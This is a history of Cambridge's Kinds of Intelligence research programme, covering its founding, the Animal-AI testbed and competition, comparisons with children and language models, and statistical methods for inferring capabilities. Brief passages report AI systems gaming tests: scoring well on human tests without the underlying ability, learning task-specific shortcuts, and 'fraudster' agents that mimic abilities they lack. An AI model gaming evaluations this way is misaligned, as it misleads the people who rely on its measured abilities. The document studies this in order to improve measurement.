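# The Kinds of Intelligence programme at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence: founding and history

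## How the programme was founded and what it set out to do, 2015–2017

Kinds of Intelligence is a research programme at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), a University of Cambridge centre for the study of artificial intelligence (AI) and its consequences. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists work together in the programme, studying machines alongside humans and other animals on the premise that human intelligence is one kind among many. The programme is as old as the centre, which opened in October 2016 and at first called it a "project".

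### The grant and the centre

On 3 December 2015 the University of Cambridge (2015) announced that the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, had granted it £10 million for a new centre on the future of AI. The Trust had called for "bold, disruptive thinking", and Cambridge had answered with a proposal from two of its institutes. One was the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), whose researchers study threats to humanity's future, from disease to AI. The other was the university's centre for research in the arts, social sciences and humanities. The new centre would stand alone, but CSER expected to collaborate with it extensively (*Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, 2015).

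Huw Price, the Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge, became director, with Zoubin Ghahramani, a professor of information engineering, as his deputy. Oxford (through its Oxford Martin School), Imperial College London, and the University of California, Berkeley joined as partners, which the centre called "Spokes". The grant was to last ten years. In *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, an undated newsletter piece for philosophers of science, Price wrote that the centre ran about ten projects, each with an academic leader, and that most of them employed one or more postdoctoral researchers.

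Stephen Hawking opened the centre on 19 October 2016, as Guihaire (2016) reported in *Stephen Hawking opens British artificial intelligence hub*. In the University of Cambridge's launch notice (2016), Price was now "Academic Director". Stephen Cave, a philosopher and former diplomat, had joined to direct the centre alongside him. Cave told Business Insider, in *Stephen Hawking hailed a new AI research centre*, that the centre had a core team of about 15, many with offices elsewhere, and planned to recruit about 12 postdoctoral researchers in the first year.

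### A project from the first day

The programme's theme predates the centre. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director and a computational biologist by background, had helped to develop the proposal. In the December 2015 announcement, he said the new centre would set CSER's concerns about advanced AI in a broader context, and the first theme he mentioned was "different kinds of intelligence".

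In an undated interview with the British Council, he said that a focus on catastrophic risk had limited what CSER could do about AI, and that people thinking about intelligence were probably Earth-centred as well as human-centred. "Kinds of Intelligence" was among the first projects planned. A group had already held a couple of preparatory meetings, with Murray Shanahan of Imperial, experts in bonobo intelligence and mathematical logic, and a machine-learning researcher. Ó hÉigeartaigh said that, because intelligence is so hard to define, they would start with "what intelligence does and work from there".

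By launch week the centre's website listed the project alongside others on autonomous weapons and on aligning AI with human values, and Business Insider reproduced the list. The centre advertised a postdoctoral post on the project in *Job – Research Associate in Human and Nonhuman Intelligence* (2016), which appeared on 18 October, the day before Hawking's speech. The post was funded for three years in the first instance, based in central Cambridge and affiliated with the Department of History and Philosophy of Science. Candidates needed a doctorate in "a relevant field", which the centre did not specify. They also had to propose their own research direction and explain what it would contribute, in a covering letter of up to 1,500 words. Applications closed on 18 November, and interviews followed on 15 December.

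### The space of possible minds

According to the advertisement, the new researcher would help to "map the space of possible intelligences". The phrase adapts one from the British philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman, whose 1984 paper was called "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". Ball (2022), a science writer, quotes the paper at length in *The Book of Minds*.

Sloman began by noting that adults differ from infants, humans from chimpanzees and mice, and all of these from machines. Even two identical computers can behave very differently if they run different programs. If minds vary this much, he argued, it is a mistake to look for one big boundary between things that have minds and things that lack them. He also rejected a smooth scale on which a thermostat has a little mind and a human a lot. In his view, the space has many divisions, in many directions, and "not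 two but many extremes". He thought it more useful to describe each sort of mind by what it can and cannot do, including internal acts such as recognising a face, and then to explain which mechanisms give it those abilities.

This is more a research programme than a theory, and for a long time few people took it up. Sloman told Ball that his thinking on the subject had been largely ignored. Ball disagrees, since several leading AI researchers credit the paper with a catalytic effect, but in 2022 he also judged that the mapping had "still scarcely begun". The phrase is also open to interpretation. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) equated minds with software and then proved mathematically that there are infinitely many of them. That result concerns the size of the space, whereas the people in Cambridge and London were interested in Sloman's question about its structure.

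Shanahan was the main link between Sloman's idea and the new centre. He is professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial. He trained in symbolic AI, which represents knowledge in sentences of logic, then spent years on computer models of the brain before he turned to neural networks. In 2016 he published an essay called "Conscious exotica", whose opening RealClearBooks reprinted as *Conscious exotica* (2020). He places chimpanzees, crows, octopuses and AI in Sloman's space, along with creatures that may have evolved on other planets and creatures that could have evolved on Earth but never did. The exotica of the title are beings that would be conscious but extremely unlike anything in terrestrial biology. He borrows his definition of intelligence from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define it as an agent's "general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".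 This definition can in principle apply to anything in the space because it doesn't refer to a brain, body or species.

In *The Space of Possible Minds*, a talk for the website Edge, Shanahan (2018) gave a reason to study the structure of this space. In humans, awareness of the world, emotion, the capacity to suffer and general problem-solving occur together. In a machine, some of these traits may occur without the others. One can imagine an AI that is plainly aware of its surroundings but feels nothing. Because the traits may not always occur together, ranking minds from lower to higher may not be enough, and researchers have to find out which traits depend on which.

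### Why the human yardstick looked inadequate

Cave argued against measuring everything by human standards in an interview with Harry Armstrong (2017), *AI: what's the worst that could happen?*. He said people had historically defined intelligence as being like humans, and then as being like certain humans. Academics had only recently accepted that crows and octopuses, whose evolutionary histories are very different from ours, might be intelligent in their own ways, and he said engineers were now building things stranger than either animal.

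Cave illustrated the difficulty with the pocket calculator. The first calculators were vastly better than people at arithmetic and could do nothing else. A machine can be extremely good at one kind of reasoning and extremely bad at another, in combinations that no human shows, so calling it "near human level" or "far below it" leaves out most of the information about its abilities. People also change what they count as intelligence; they thought chess required it until a machine played it well. Cave added a political reason to care about how intelligence is judged. Western philosophers have a long tradition of holding that the intelligent should rule, and being judged intelligent can bring power and rights.

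In *What are the minds of non-human creatures really like?*, an article for the university by Becky Allen (2017), Price said that intelligence "seems multidimensional". He therefore found it more helpful to think in terms of skills or capabilities, including those of machines.

The best evidence in Allen's article comes from birds. Nicola Clayton, Cambridge's professor of comparative cognition (the experimental comparison of mental abilities across species), was one of several biologists involved in the new centre. Her research on planning was separate from the project, but it shows what the founders had in mind. A female digger wasp appears to plan ahead when she digs a burrow, stocks it with caterpillars and lays her eggs, but she cannot adapt if an experimenter takes the caterpillars away.

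Clayton tested western scrub-jays, members of the crow family, in a different way. For six days the birds lived in three connected rooms, and each night she shut them in one of the two end rooms. They got breakfast in only one of these. After three nights in each, the jays received seeds in the evening and could hide them at either end. They hid them in the room without breakfast. They could not have been following a habit of stocking that room, because until then they had only had powdered food, which they could not hide.

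This clever experiment supports the founders' point in two ways. First, birds and humans last shared an ancestor more than 300 million years ago and their brains are structured differently, so something like planning seems to have evolved twice. Second, the wasp and the jay seem equally able to plan ahead until an experimenter interferes, so success at a task is a poor guide to the ability behind it. Clayton also concludes that the birds imagine the future, which goes further than her observations of where they put the seeds.

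Not everyone around the centre thought biology had much to teach AI. Sean Holden, a machine-learning researcher in Cambridge's Computer Laboratory, told Allen that most work in his field does not start from biology, because it is hard to work out how brains do things. He said he would be ecstatic to build a robot that could put a cover on a duvet.

The founders still used humans as a yardstick in some ways. Cave complained that too many people treated human-level AI as the goal, yet one of the project's declared purposes was to predict artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that humans can. In his essay, Shanahan adopts a definition of intelligence that doesn't mention humans, then observes that no computer matches the generality of human intelligence. This need not be a contradiction, since a description of many kinds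 of minds can include the human mind as a reference point. The project therefore had two tasks, to describe the full range of minds and to say how far machines were from the human one.

### The statement of aims

The centre set out its reasoning on the programme's page, *Kinds of intelligence*, and in a shorter version of the same text in the 2016 advertisement. Computers beat humans at many tasks, but nobody knows whether or when AGI will arrive. One obstacle is that intelligence is hard to define. AI researchers have taken their definitions partly from logic and theories of rationality, and partly from psychology and neurobiology. Biologists, meanwhile, have learned more about how general intelligence evolved in animals and how it relates to brain size, processing speed and culture. The project would use these biological findings to criticise and improve AI's current notions of general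 intelligence. Its "ultimate aim" was to map possible intelligences, "biological, artificial, and hybrid", which would allow better predictions of AGI and better assessments of its benefits and risks. The centre named Google DeepMind and Vicarious as industry partners.

The last step in this reasoning, from a map of minds to a technology forecast, is the weak one. The centre did not explain how the map would help, but an example from Shanahan's Edge talk suggests how the argument might go. In his laboratory at Imperial, he had set up DeepMind's DQN, a program that learns Atari video games from scratch. It reached superhuman scores in many games, but it first spent hours being "utterly useless" at Space Invaders because it had no notion of objects or of simple rules about what follows what. Someone who saw only the final scores would think general intelligence was close, whereas someone with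 a list of the abilities that animals and humans bring to a new situation would see what was missing and could watch for it. Such a list would help people judge the present state of AI, but they could not use it to predict how long the missing abilities will take to build.

"Hybrid" was also left undefined. Cave's remark to Armstrong that people would increasingly work in "AI-human teams" probably comes closest to a definition.

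### Who led it at the start

The centre's advertisement of October 2016 is the earliest dated document to name a leader. It describes the project as "led by Dr Marta Halina and involving partners at Imperial College". Halina is a philosopher of cognitive science who studies how apes communicate by gesture and whether animals understand what others see or want. She received her doctorate in philosophy and science studies from the University of California, San Diego, in 2013 and came to Cambridge a year later, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Marta Halina*. The European Moral Psychology Research Group's *Marta Halina* lists her 2017 essay "Octopuses as conscious exotica", so she had taken up Shanahan's phrase "conscious exotica" within a year or so.

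Later sources also name Marta Halina as the programme's leader. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, which funded a follow-on project from July 2018, wrote in *Creative Intelligence* of "the Kinds of Intelligence project led by Marta Halina", and an early University of Cambridge staff list gives her title as Programme Director.

Sources closer to Imperial give a slightly different account. Shanahan, who led the college's part in the centre, described the study of Sloman's space as "one of the Imperial projects" in an interview with Nancy Mendoza, *Artificial intelligence: a force for good or evil?*, and named Clayton and Lucy Cheke as collaborators in Cambridge. The web address CSER used to link to the interview suggests that it dates from January 2016. On 12 October 2016 Rowland Manthorpe reported in WIRED UK that Shanahan was leading one of the centre's nine projects, but the passage,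 as quoted in the encyclopedia article *Murray Shanahan*, does not identify the project. It could have been Kinds of Intelligence, or Shanahan may instead have led Imperial's work on making the decisions of AI systems transparent. The plan may also have changed during the year.

Imperial College London (2024) claimed "a major role since the Centre's inception" in the project, which is plausible and a weaker claim than leadership. Halina led the project when the centre opened and was its founding lead in that sense, though none of these sources gives anyone the title of founder. Shanahan brought in the idea of the space of possible minds and led Imperial's side.

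The undated staff list credits Templeton funding, so it is unlikely to be older than mid-2018. It shows which disciplines the project had brought together by the time it was compiled. Cheke is listed as a lecturer in psychology at Cambridge. She has spent years testing learning and memory in animals, children and adults. OECD's *Lucy Cheke* describes her emphasis as the "pattern, rather than sum, of performance", which is an argument against measuring intelligence by a single yardstick. Shanahan's interview shows that she was involved early. The list also includes the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik at Berkeley, the robot ethicist Alan Winfield in Bristol and the philosopher Adrian Currie in Exeter.

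José Hernández-Orallo, listed as a professor of computer science at the Technical University of Valencia, brought the theory of measurement. He wrote in *Warning! Intelligence Not Included* (2017) that while others were debating whether superintelligence was dangerous, he was fascinated by what intelligence is and how to measure it "in all its forms and degrees". His book *The Measure of All Minds* (2017) starts from the practical complaint that new AI systems game the usual tests. A program can score well on a test made for humans without having the ability that the test measures in humans.

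Hernández-Orallo's remedy was to stop using humans as the reference and to treat every life form as a particular case of something more general. He kept the tools of human psychometrics and animal cognition but rebuilt them on algorithmic information theory, which measures a thing's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. This offers a way to define a task's difficulty without asking how hard people find it. The chapter list he published covers task difficulty, the arrangement of abilities, collective and hybrid systems, and universal tests. Of everything the early members wrote, this came closest to a method for mapping kinds of intelligence. He was working with the Cambridge group by November 2017, when he co-wrote *Mapping Intelligence* (Bhatnagar, Alexandrova and colleagues, 2017) with fifteen others, including Halina, Cheke, Price and Cave.

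### The first researchers

Henry Shevlin joined CFI in May 2017, according to his CV (Shevlin 2024), which lists Halina as his former line manager. He had finished a philosophy doctorate at the City University of New York in September 2016, on consciousness, perception and short-term memory. His supervisor was Peter Godfrey-Smith, whose book on octopus minds was the subject of Halina's 2017 essay. Shevlin probably filled the post advertised in October, since he started five months after the interviews, but his CV does not mention the advertisement. He also set up a Kinds of Intelligence reading group in Cambridge, and he describes himself as the founder of that group, not of the programme.

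Karina Vold came to the centre the same year with a doctorate in philosophy from McGill University. While still a student, she wrote in *Karina Vold* that her research there concerned the extended mind thesis, which holds that part of a person's mental life may take place outside the brain and body, for instance in a notebook. Accepting the thesis makes it harder to say where one mind stops, and makes "hybrid" intelligence seem less exotic. It was still unusual in 2017 for a philosopher to work on AI. "People were like, really?", she told the University of Toronto in *In the mind of the machine*.

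The third early researcher, Matthew Crosby, worked in Shanahan's laboratory at Imperial. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence records this under his later name, Matthew McGill. He was on the project by December 2017, when TWIML interviewed him in *Philosophy of Intelligence with Matthew Crosby* (2017) after the Kinds of Intelligence symposium at NIPS, a large machine-learning conference in California.

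## Mapping minds and testing AI with animal experiments

The Kinds of Intelligence symposium at NIPS took place in Long Beach on 7 December 2017, from 2 pm to 9:30 pm. Hernández-Orallo and Crosby organised it with Ghahramani, Adrian Weller of Cambridge and Tomaso Poggio of MIT. In the abstract, they complained that AI researchers had concentrated on specific tasks, sometimes "simply by an accident of research trends". The schedule published by MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines lists one session on kinds of intelligence beyond the human, one on how to measure them, and one on which kinds society needs. The talks included one by the political theorist David Runciman on states and corporations as artificial agents.

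Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, defended the focus on human-like intelligence in a talk called "Types of intelligence: why human-like AI is important". The closing panel discussed whether to prioritise human-like AI "or something different". The disagreement is partly about purpose. People who want to understand the human mind, or want machines that work easily alongside humans, have good reason to build machines that think as humans do, but this is a less useful way to find out what kinds of mind are possible.

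### The atlas of intelligence

*Mapping Intelligence*, a paper that Bhatnagar and fifteen colleagues published on 29 August 2018, sets out the plan for the programme's Atlas of Intelligences. The atlas would combine an inventory of minds, a catalogue of behavioural tests and a shared store of results. It had to be able to include living and extinct animals, past and present AI systems, people who think with the help of machines, swarms, companies and imaginary beings. Users would choose which dimensions to plot. The data were not meant to favour any theory, so that people who disagree about what intelligence is could use the same atlas.

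Bhatnagar and colleagues use two existing maps to illustrate the main difficulty. Shanahan had placed a wide range of creatures and machines according to how human-like and how conscious they are, but he did so without measurements. The other map plots scores on tests of physical and social skills, but only for human children, chimpanzees and orangutans. Bhatnagar and colleagues wanted a map as broad as Shanahan's that was also based on data. They also objected to the usual charts in AI papers, which set human performance at 100% and measure everything else against it. They called this a "Ptolemaic model", after the astronomer who put the Earth at the centre.

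Getting both coverage and evidence requires giving the same tests to very different minds. The paper acknowledged that few test batteries work across species, let alone for AI. Including imaginary minds adds to the problem because nobody can test them. The paper was presented as a first step and recommended starting small. Animal-AI, a simulated arena where AI agents take tests modelled on animal experiments, was one such small start.

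### The Animal-AI Olympics

When Crosby and Beyret, both at Imperial, announced the competition in 2019, they wrote that the field had made great progress on the hard problems and "it is now time to tackle the easy ones". They meant problems that are easy for an animal, such as walking round a fence to reach food. McGill, Beyret and Halina (2019) explained in *Challenge Accepted* that entrants would not know the exact tests in advance, because animals do not know theirs either. Entrants had to submit an agent they expected to find food in whatever situation it met.

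This rule matters because AI researchers often train a system repeatedly on the same task they later use to test it, and the system can then learn a shortcut that works only on that task. Comparative psychologists try to prevent this by testing the same skill in several ways and often counting only an animal's first encounter with a new set-up.

Crosby, Beyret and colleagues (2020) describe the contest in *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition*. The agent is a ball in a small walled arena. It receives an image of what is in front of it and can move forwards or backwards and turn left or right. Green and yellow food both bring rewards, but green food also ends the round. Touching a red object ends the round in failure. The organisers built their tests from walls, ramps, tunnels, transparent cylinders and pushable blocks. To pass, an agent generally has to collect all the food it can within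 the time limit.

The 300 tasks had three variants each, making 900 tests in 12 categories. Nine categories had direct links to animal experiments. Another contained simple exercises to check whether an agent could cope with the arena at all. The last two were specific to AI. In one, the organisers changed colours or added surprises such as a roof, and in the other they switched off the lights partway through.

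Sixty teams worked on their agents over four months. For comparison, the organisers wrote a simple agent that steers towards food-coloured pixels and away from red ones. The table gives the percentage of tests passed. The mean covers only the entries that beat the simple agent overall, and the best scores come from several entries.

| Category | Tests | Simple agent | Mean entry | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
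| Introductory | 162 | 56.7 | 61.0 | 75.6 |
| Y-mazes (choosing between two visible rewards) | 69 | 72.5 | 76.3 | 88.4 |
| Detours | 45 | 0.0 | 17.5 | 31.1 |
| Radial mazes (remembering which arms are empty) | 54 | 7.4 | 30.5 | 51.9 |
| Spatial elimination (working out where food must be) | 27 | 0.0 | 14.3 | 25.9 |
| Delayed gratification | 30 | 32.1 | 29.0 | 50.0 |
| Support and gravity | 27 | 40.7 | 30.6 | 44.4 |
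| Object permanence | 90 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 25.6 |
| Numerosity (choosing the larger amount) | 90 | 41.1 | 40.7 | 50.0 |
| Tool use | 126 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 9.5 |
| Changed appearance | 90 | 26.7 | 35.0 | 54.4 |
| Lights out | 90 | 28.9 | 40.5 | 57.8 |

Even an imaginary agent with the best score in every category would have passed only about 440 of the 900 tests. Tool use was the weakest category, followed by object permanence. Passing a test also doesn't prove that an agent has the ability being tested. The simple agent cannot count, yet it passed 41% of the numerosity tests, slightly more than the average entry. A larger amount of food fills more of the view with the right colour, so an agent can often choose correctly without any sense of number.

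Denys Makoviichuk won with an agent called Trrrrr. Like most entrants, he used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. He designed training arenas by hand, watched how the agent behaved in them, and changed the training to correct its faults. He also gave the agent a small reward for moving upwards, which made it seek out ramps. This helped in some tests, but in another, where food had dropped into a hole, researchers later saw Trrrrr circling on a large ramp instead of looking for the food.

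Object permanence is the knowledge that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. Chicks a few days old behave as if they have it. In a typical test, the food disappears and the agent must find it, sometimes by noticing that only one of two screens is big enough to hide it. The simple agent scored zero because it follows only what it can see. The best entry, ironbar, passed 23 of the 90 tests, according to the Animal-AI Olympics results page, and the top ten entries averaged 9%.

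### Children, newer agents and language models

*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, May 2022) compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 agents from the 2019 competition. The children played 40 of the tests at home as an online game. The researchers excluded children and agents that could not manage basic food-finding. On average, the children earned 61% of the available points and the agents 34%. The two groups did about equally well at finding food in the open and at choosing the better of two visible rewards. The children did clearly better on everything harder, including object permanence, although both groups did badly at tool use.

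One pair of tests shows how fragile the agents' successes were. Both use a Y-shaped fence, and they differ only in where the agent and the food start. Trrrrr did well on one and very badly on the other. An agent that understood detours would have done well on both, so Trrrrr had probably learned something narrower.

Voudouris, Slater and colleagues presented Animal-AI 3 in *The Animal-AI Environment* in December 2023. This version turned the arena into a general laboratory. It added buttons and food dispensers, and the ball could now look like a hedgehog, a panda or a pig, which helps when testing children. By then the library contained more than 12,000 tests of object permanence alone.

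In the February 2025 journal version of *The Animal-AI Environment*, the team also ran newer learning methods on the original 900 tests. One was Dreamer-v3, which learns to predict how its surroundings will change and had recently set records in Minecraft. It would have come 25th of 64 in the 2019 competition, just ahead of a new rule-based agent in 27th place. PPO, a standard method and the basis of the 2019 winner, would have come 61st, one place behind an agent that acts at random.

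This result is strange because the researchers trained both newer agents on one variant of every task, whereas the 2019 entrants had seen none of them. The most likely explanation is that Makoviichuk spent months adjusting his training arenas and rewards to the problem. He also trained for 70 million steps, compared with 25 million for the newer agents. PPO finished both first and near the bottom, depending on who trained it, so a ranking on Animal-AI reflects the training at least as much as the algorithm.

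In October 2024, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues next tested large language models, connecting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to the arena in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*. Each model received pictures and replied with short commands to go, turn or think, with no special training for the task. The models could complete tests of this kind, but children outperformed them on the same 40 tests. All three models are now several generations old, so the result doesn't show how well the models of late 2026 would do. Researchers were still studying object permanence in September 2026, when *Training Object Permanence in World Models* addressed it in world models, which are AI systems that predict how a scene will unfold.

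### Theories of what to compare

A test battery can rank agents without explaining why minds differ. Two projects funded by the Templeton World Charity Foundation tried to explain those differences, and Halina played a leading role in both.

Creative Intelligence ran from 25 July 2018 to 31 December 2019 with a grant of $214,733. It started from a common complaint that the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, leaves out creativity. The Templeton World Charity Foundation describes the project's aim as an account of creativity with several dimensions that would apply to animals and machines without taking human creativity as the model. Halina's collaborators included Gopnik and the AI researcher Stuart Russell at Berkeley, and scientists in Leipzig and Canberra. The plan follows Sloman's advice to describe a mind by what it can and cannot do, but covers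 only creativity.

Halina launched a more ambitious project, Major Transitions in the Evolution of Cognition, in November 2020 with Andrew Barron of Macquarie University and Colin Klein of the Australian National University. They proposed that, as cognition evolved, a handful of major changes in how information flows through a system produced five types of cognitive system, each with abilities that the previous type could not have. They wanted an alternative to two familiar explanations of animal intelligence. In one, cognition is simple learning, limited by brain size and body type. In the other, each lineage has its own collection of specialised modules. Either may be true, but neither gives researchers a good way to compare a bee with an ape, or an ape with a machine. The Templeton World Charity Foundation concedes that much of the proposal is speculative, but says it rests on specific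 hypotheses that researchers can test.

Animal-AI was to provide some of those tests. In July 2021 the centre advertised a two-year post, reproduced in C2D3's *Research Associate (Fixed Term)*, for someone to turn the theory into algorithms or neural networks and test them in the arena. This would be a better use of Animal-AI than producing another league table. If two agents differ only in how information flows through them, and only one can find hidden food, the researchers have learned something about what causes that ability.

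The programme also held conferences on the philosophy and cognitive science of non-human minds. In 2021 Henry Shevlin and Ali Boyle replaced the usual conference with online workshops. The first, on 24 and 25 June, included talks on empathy in great apes and on loving and hating robots (Shevlin and Boyle, 2021, *Kinds of Intelligence Workshop 1*). The second, on 23 and 24 September, included a keynote on consciousness, another of the programme's interests, by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (Shevlin and Boyle, 2021, *Kinds of Intelligence 2*). His topic was borderline cases, in which it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that a creature has experiences. If such cases exist, a map of minds cannot simply divide minds into conscious and unconscious.

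### What a failed test shows

Animal experiments rely on many assumptions about the subject. Crosby and colleagues note, for example, that it must be able to move and to recognise the relevant objects, and must want the food. A psychologist can usually assume all this of a hungry crow, but an engineer has to train an AI agent to meet these conditions, and the training may not fully succeed.

In the 2019 gravity tests, entries did worse on average than the simple agent. The organisers watched the agents and found that many ignored any food in the top half of their view, probably because they had trained with food on the ground and had never learned that food higher up was worth having. These agents' scores were therefore poor evidence about whether they understood gravity.

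Children had a similar problem. In two of the tests that Voudouris and colleagues gave them, the player has to use a large hook-shaped block to drag food out of a danger zone. The average child failed both, although human infants solve comparable string-pulling problems at about 42 weeks. An eight-year-old surely understands pulling at least as well as a baby, but the game has no action for pulling, and the hook is too big to see all at once. Experience with video games also explained the children's scores better than age did. The limits of the virtual body could therefore hide abilities in machines as well as in children.

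The researchers' best reply is to pair each test with a control that makes the same demands except for the ability being tested. Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, with 30 children aged 4 to 7, five versions each of PPO and Dreamer-v3, and a rule-based agent with no memory that goes to visible food. In one task, the agent watches from a ramp as food drops into one of several holes, and must then climb down into the right one. The hole hides the food in the test version, but in the control version the holes are shallow enough that the food stays visible.

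The children passed 71% of the controls and 69% of the tests, so hiding the food hardly affected them. The best Dreamer agent passed 70% of the controls but only 6% of the tests. It matched the children when the food was in view, so its failures can't be explained by poor movement, poor vision or unreliable food-seeking, as failures in the gravity tests could. Another agent, a version of PPO, failed 95% of the basic exercises, so its failures with hidden food are uninformative.

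An agent can also pass without any idea that the food still exists. For example, it might go to the place where it last saw the food, which works in the task with holes. The researchers therefore added a task modelled on the chick experiments. Food starts rolling from the middle of the arena, the lights go out before it reaches either side, and when they come back on it is behind a wall. Here it helps to go to the largest wall rather than to where the food was last seen, but that strategy fails in the task with holes, which has no walls. The rule-based agent, which has no memory, passed 49% of the hidden-food tests in the chick task but only 4% of those with holes. Only the children did well on every kind of hidden-food test, and the researchers concluded that none of the artificial agents had robust object permanence.

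That conclusion holds for the agents as trained. It is weaker as a claim about what the agents lacked, since an agent might register that the food still exists but forget which hole it fell into. It is weaker still as a claim about the learning methods, because the best Dreamer agent had trained only on basic and control tasks, where it rarely needed to remember anything out of sight. Voudouris and colleagues limit their result to "the parameters and curricula used in this study".

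The number of controls also grows quickly. The 2024 experiment needed 4,202 tasks to examine one ability, and an agent can fail for several reasons at once. In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) therefore built 30 artificial subjects whose abilities they knew in advance. Some, called "Achilles heel" agents, have object permanence but fail because of some other weakness. "Fraudsters" lack object permanence but behave as if they had it. A total score can easily rank a fraudster above an agent with the real ability, so the team used statistical models called measurement layouts, which account for the demands of each test.

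## From animal tests to the evaluation of language models, 2021–2026

The programme's purpose was changing while the team worked on measurement layouts. In its early years, the programme studied machines as one kind of mind among several. From 2021 the researchers put most of their effort into evaluating machines, and experiments on animals and children served mainly as a source of methods. According to the OECD's profile of Cheke, she had recently begun testing AI agents as well as animals and people. In an undated blog post for the programme, Voudouris wrote that its members treat AI systems as "another kingdom of species". The two research themes he described, Animal-AI and the statistics of inferring capabilities from test results, both concern testing AI.

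### RECOG-AI and the work on skills

The largest project of this period was RECOG-AI, short for Robust Evaluation of Cognitive Capabilities and Generality in Artificial Intelligence. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded it from 2021 to 2023, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *RECOG-AI*. It had three work packages:

- **A framework for evaluation.** The researchers would break a capability such as object permanence into skills, such as finding a hidden reward. They would then turn each skill into tests, and each test into many versions that differ only on the surface.
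- **A protocol for existing benchmarks.** A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks. The team wanted to reinterpret scores on well-known benchmarks as evidence about capabilities, which meant working out what each one really requires.
- **A new 3D benchmark.** This would extend Animal-AI.

Danaja Rutar was a research associate on the project (St John's College, Cambridge, *Ms Danaja Rutar*). She wrote the measurement-layout paper with Cheke, Hernández-Orallo, John Burden, Ryan Burnell and Voudouris. The same six had published a forerunner, "Not a Number", in 2022.

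The group was also involved in an OECD project on AI and human skills. Judging which parts of a job a machine could do requires describing the job and the machine in the same terms. *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, Hernández-Orallo's chapter in the project's first volume, reviewed how psychologists and AI researchers classify abilities and proposed a list of 14 for describing AI systems.

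### Two systems that both score 70%

An example with invented numbers shows why the group distrusted total scores. Systems A and B take the same 100 tests, of which 70 require remembering two things and 30 require remembering eight.

| System | Passes with two things to remember | Passes with eight | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 70% |
| B | 49 of 70 | 21 of 30 | 70% |

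Suppose someone wants to use one of them for a job with 100 tasks, 90 of which involve remembering eight things. Based on their total scores, both should complete about 70. A model that compares each task's demands with each system's capabilities predicts that A will complete about 10 and B about 70. If every task involved remembering only two things, A would be the better choice, with about 100 successes to B's 70.

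The forecast for A depends on the diagnosis being right. If the 30 tests that A failed were also the only ones with long instructions, poor reading would explain the failures just as well as poor memory. To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers need some tests with long instructions and little to remember, and others with short instructions and a lot to remember. They call this kind of cross-checking triangulation.

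### How a measurement layout works

In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden and colleagues turn this reasoning into a statistical method. They describe each test by its features, such as how far away the food is, and the system by a "cognitive profile" with three parts: its capabilities, its biases (such as a preference for turning left) and its robustness, which covers unexplained unreliability. The measurement layout is a network of formulas that connects the features and the profile to the chance of success.

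Starting with almost no assumptions about the profile, the team uses a computer to find the profiles that would best account for the system's passes and failures. The researchers can then use these profiles to forecast the system's results on a new test.

They tried this on 68 entrants in the 2019 Animal-AI competition, using 69 simple food-finding tests. Leaving out the adjustments for bias and noise, the layout is roughly:

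chance of success = S(navigation ability − distance of food) × S(visual ability − smallness of food)

The function S turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 when ability equals demand and approaches 1 as ability increasingly exceeds demand. The researchers multiply the two parts because an agent needs both skills. Perfect eyesight, for example, doesn't help an agent that cannot move. If either skill were enough by itself, they would add the two parts instead.

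Two of the entrants resemble A and B. Juohmaru passed 54% of the tests and did worse as the food got smaller and further away, so the layout gave it middling abilities. Sparklemotion passed 36%, but its failures had little to do with size or distance. The team held back a fifth of the tests and forecast their results. The layouts predicted these results more accurately than the total score did for entrants with success rates between 20% and 70%. Entrants that passed or failed nearly everything had little variation in their results to explain.

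In a harder trial, half of the team designed the 30 artificial subjects and the other half, the modellers, had to work out the subjects' profiles from the results alone. The modellers' descriptions were right about 75% of the time, and they were very good at spotting the weakness of an "Achilles heel" agent. However, they missed the "fraudsters", such as an agent that went to the place where it last saw the food. Another agent had object permanence only in tests with cups. The layout did not include cups as a feature, so the modellers wrongly concluded that the agent lacked object permanence and had trouble with platforms.

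A layout can distinguish only between explanations that its designers thought of and built tests for. So experts have to construct a new layout for each kind of test, which is slow and expensive.

### What the group asked other researchers to publish

Such an analysis also needs the result of each test, which AI researchers seldom publish. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) asked them to start doing so in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, a policy article in *Science*. Five of the 16 authors were at CFI. The others included Shanahan, by then at DeepMind as well as Imperial, and Tenenbaum, who had defended human-like AI at the 2017 symposium.

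Burnell and colleagues' main example is a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women but only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Testing it only on light-skinned faces would sharply raise its measured accuracy without improving the program. They also cite a 2018 analysis, which they call recent, that found only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results.

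They made four recommendations:

- Break results down by the features that affect performance, and explain any averaging.
- Design benchmarks to test specific capabilities, vary the important features systematically, and label each item with them.
- Release every recorded result for every system on every item.
- Release the information about each item that other people need to repeat or extend the analysis.

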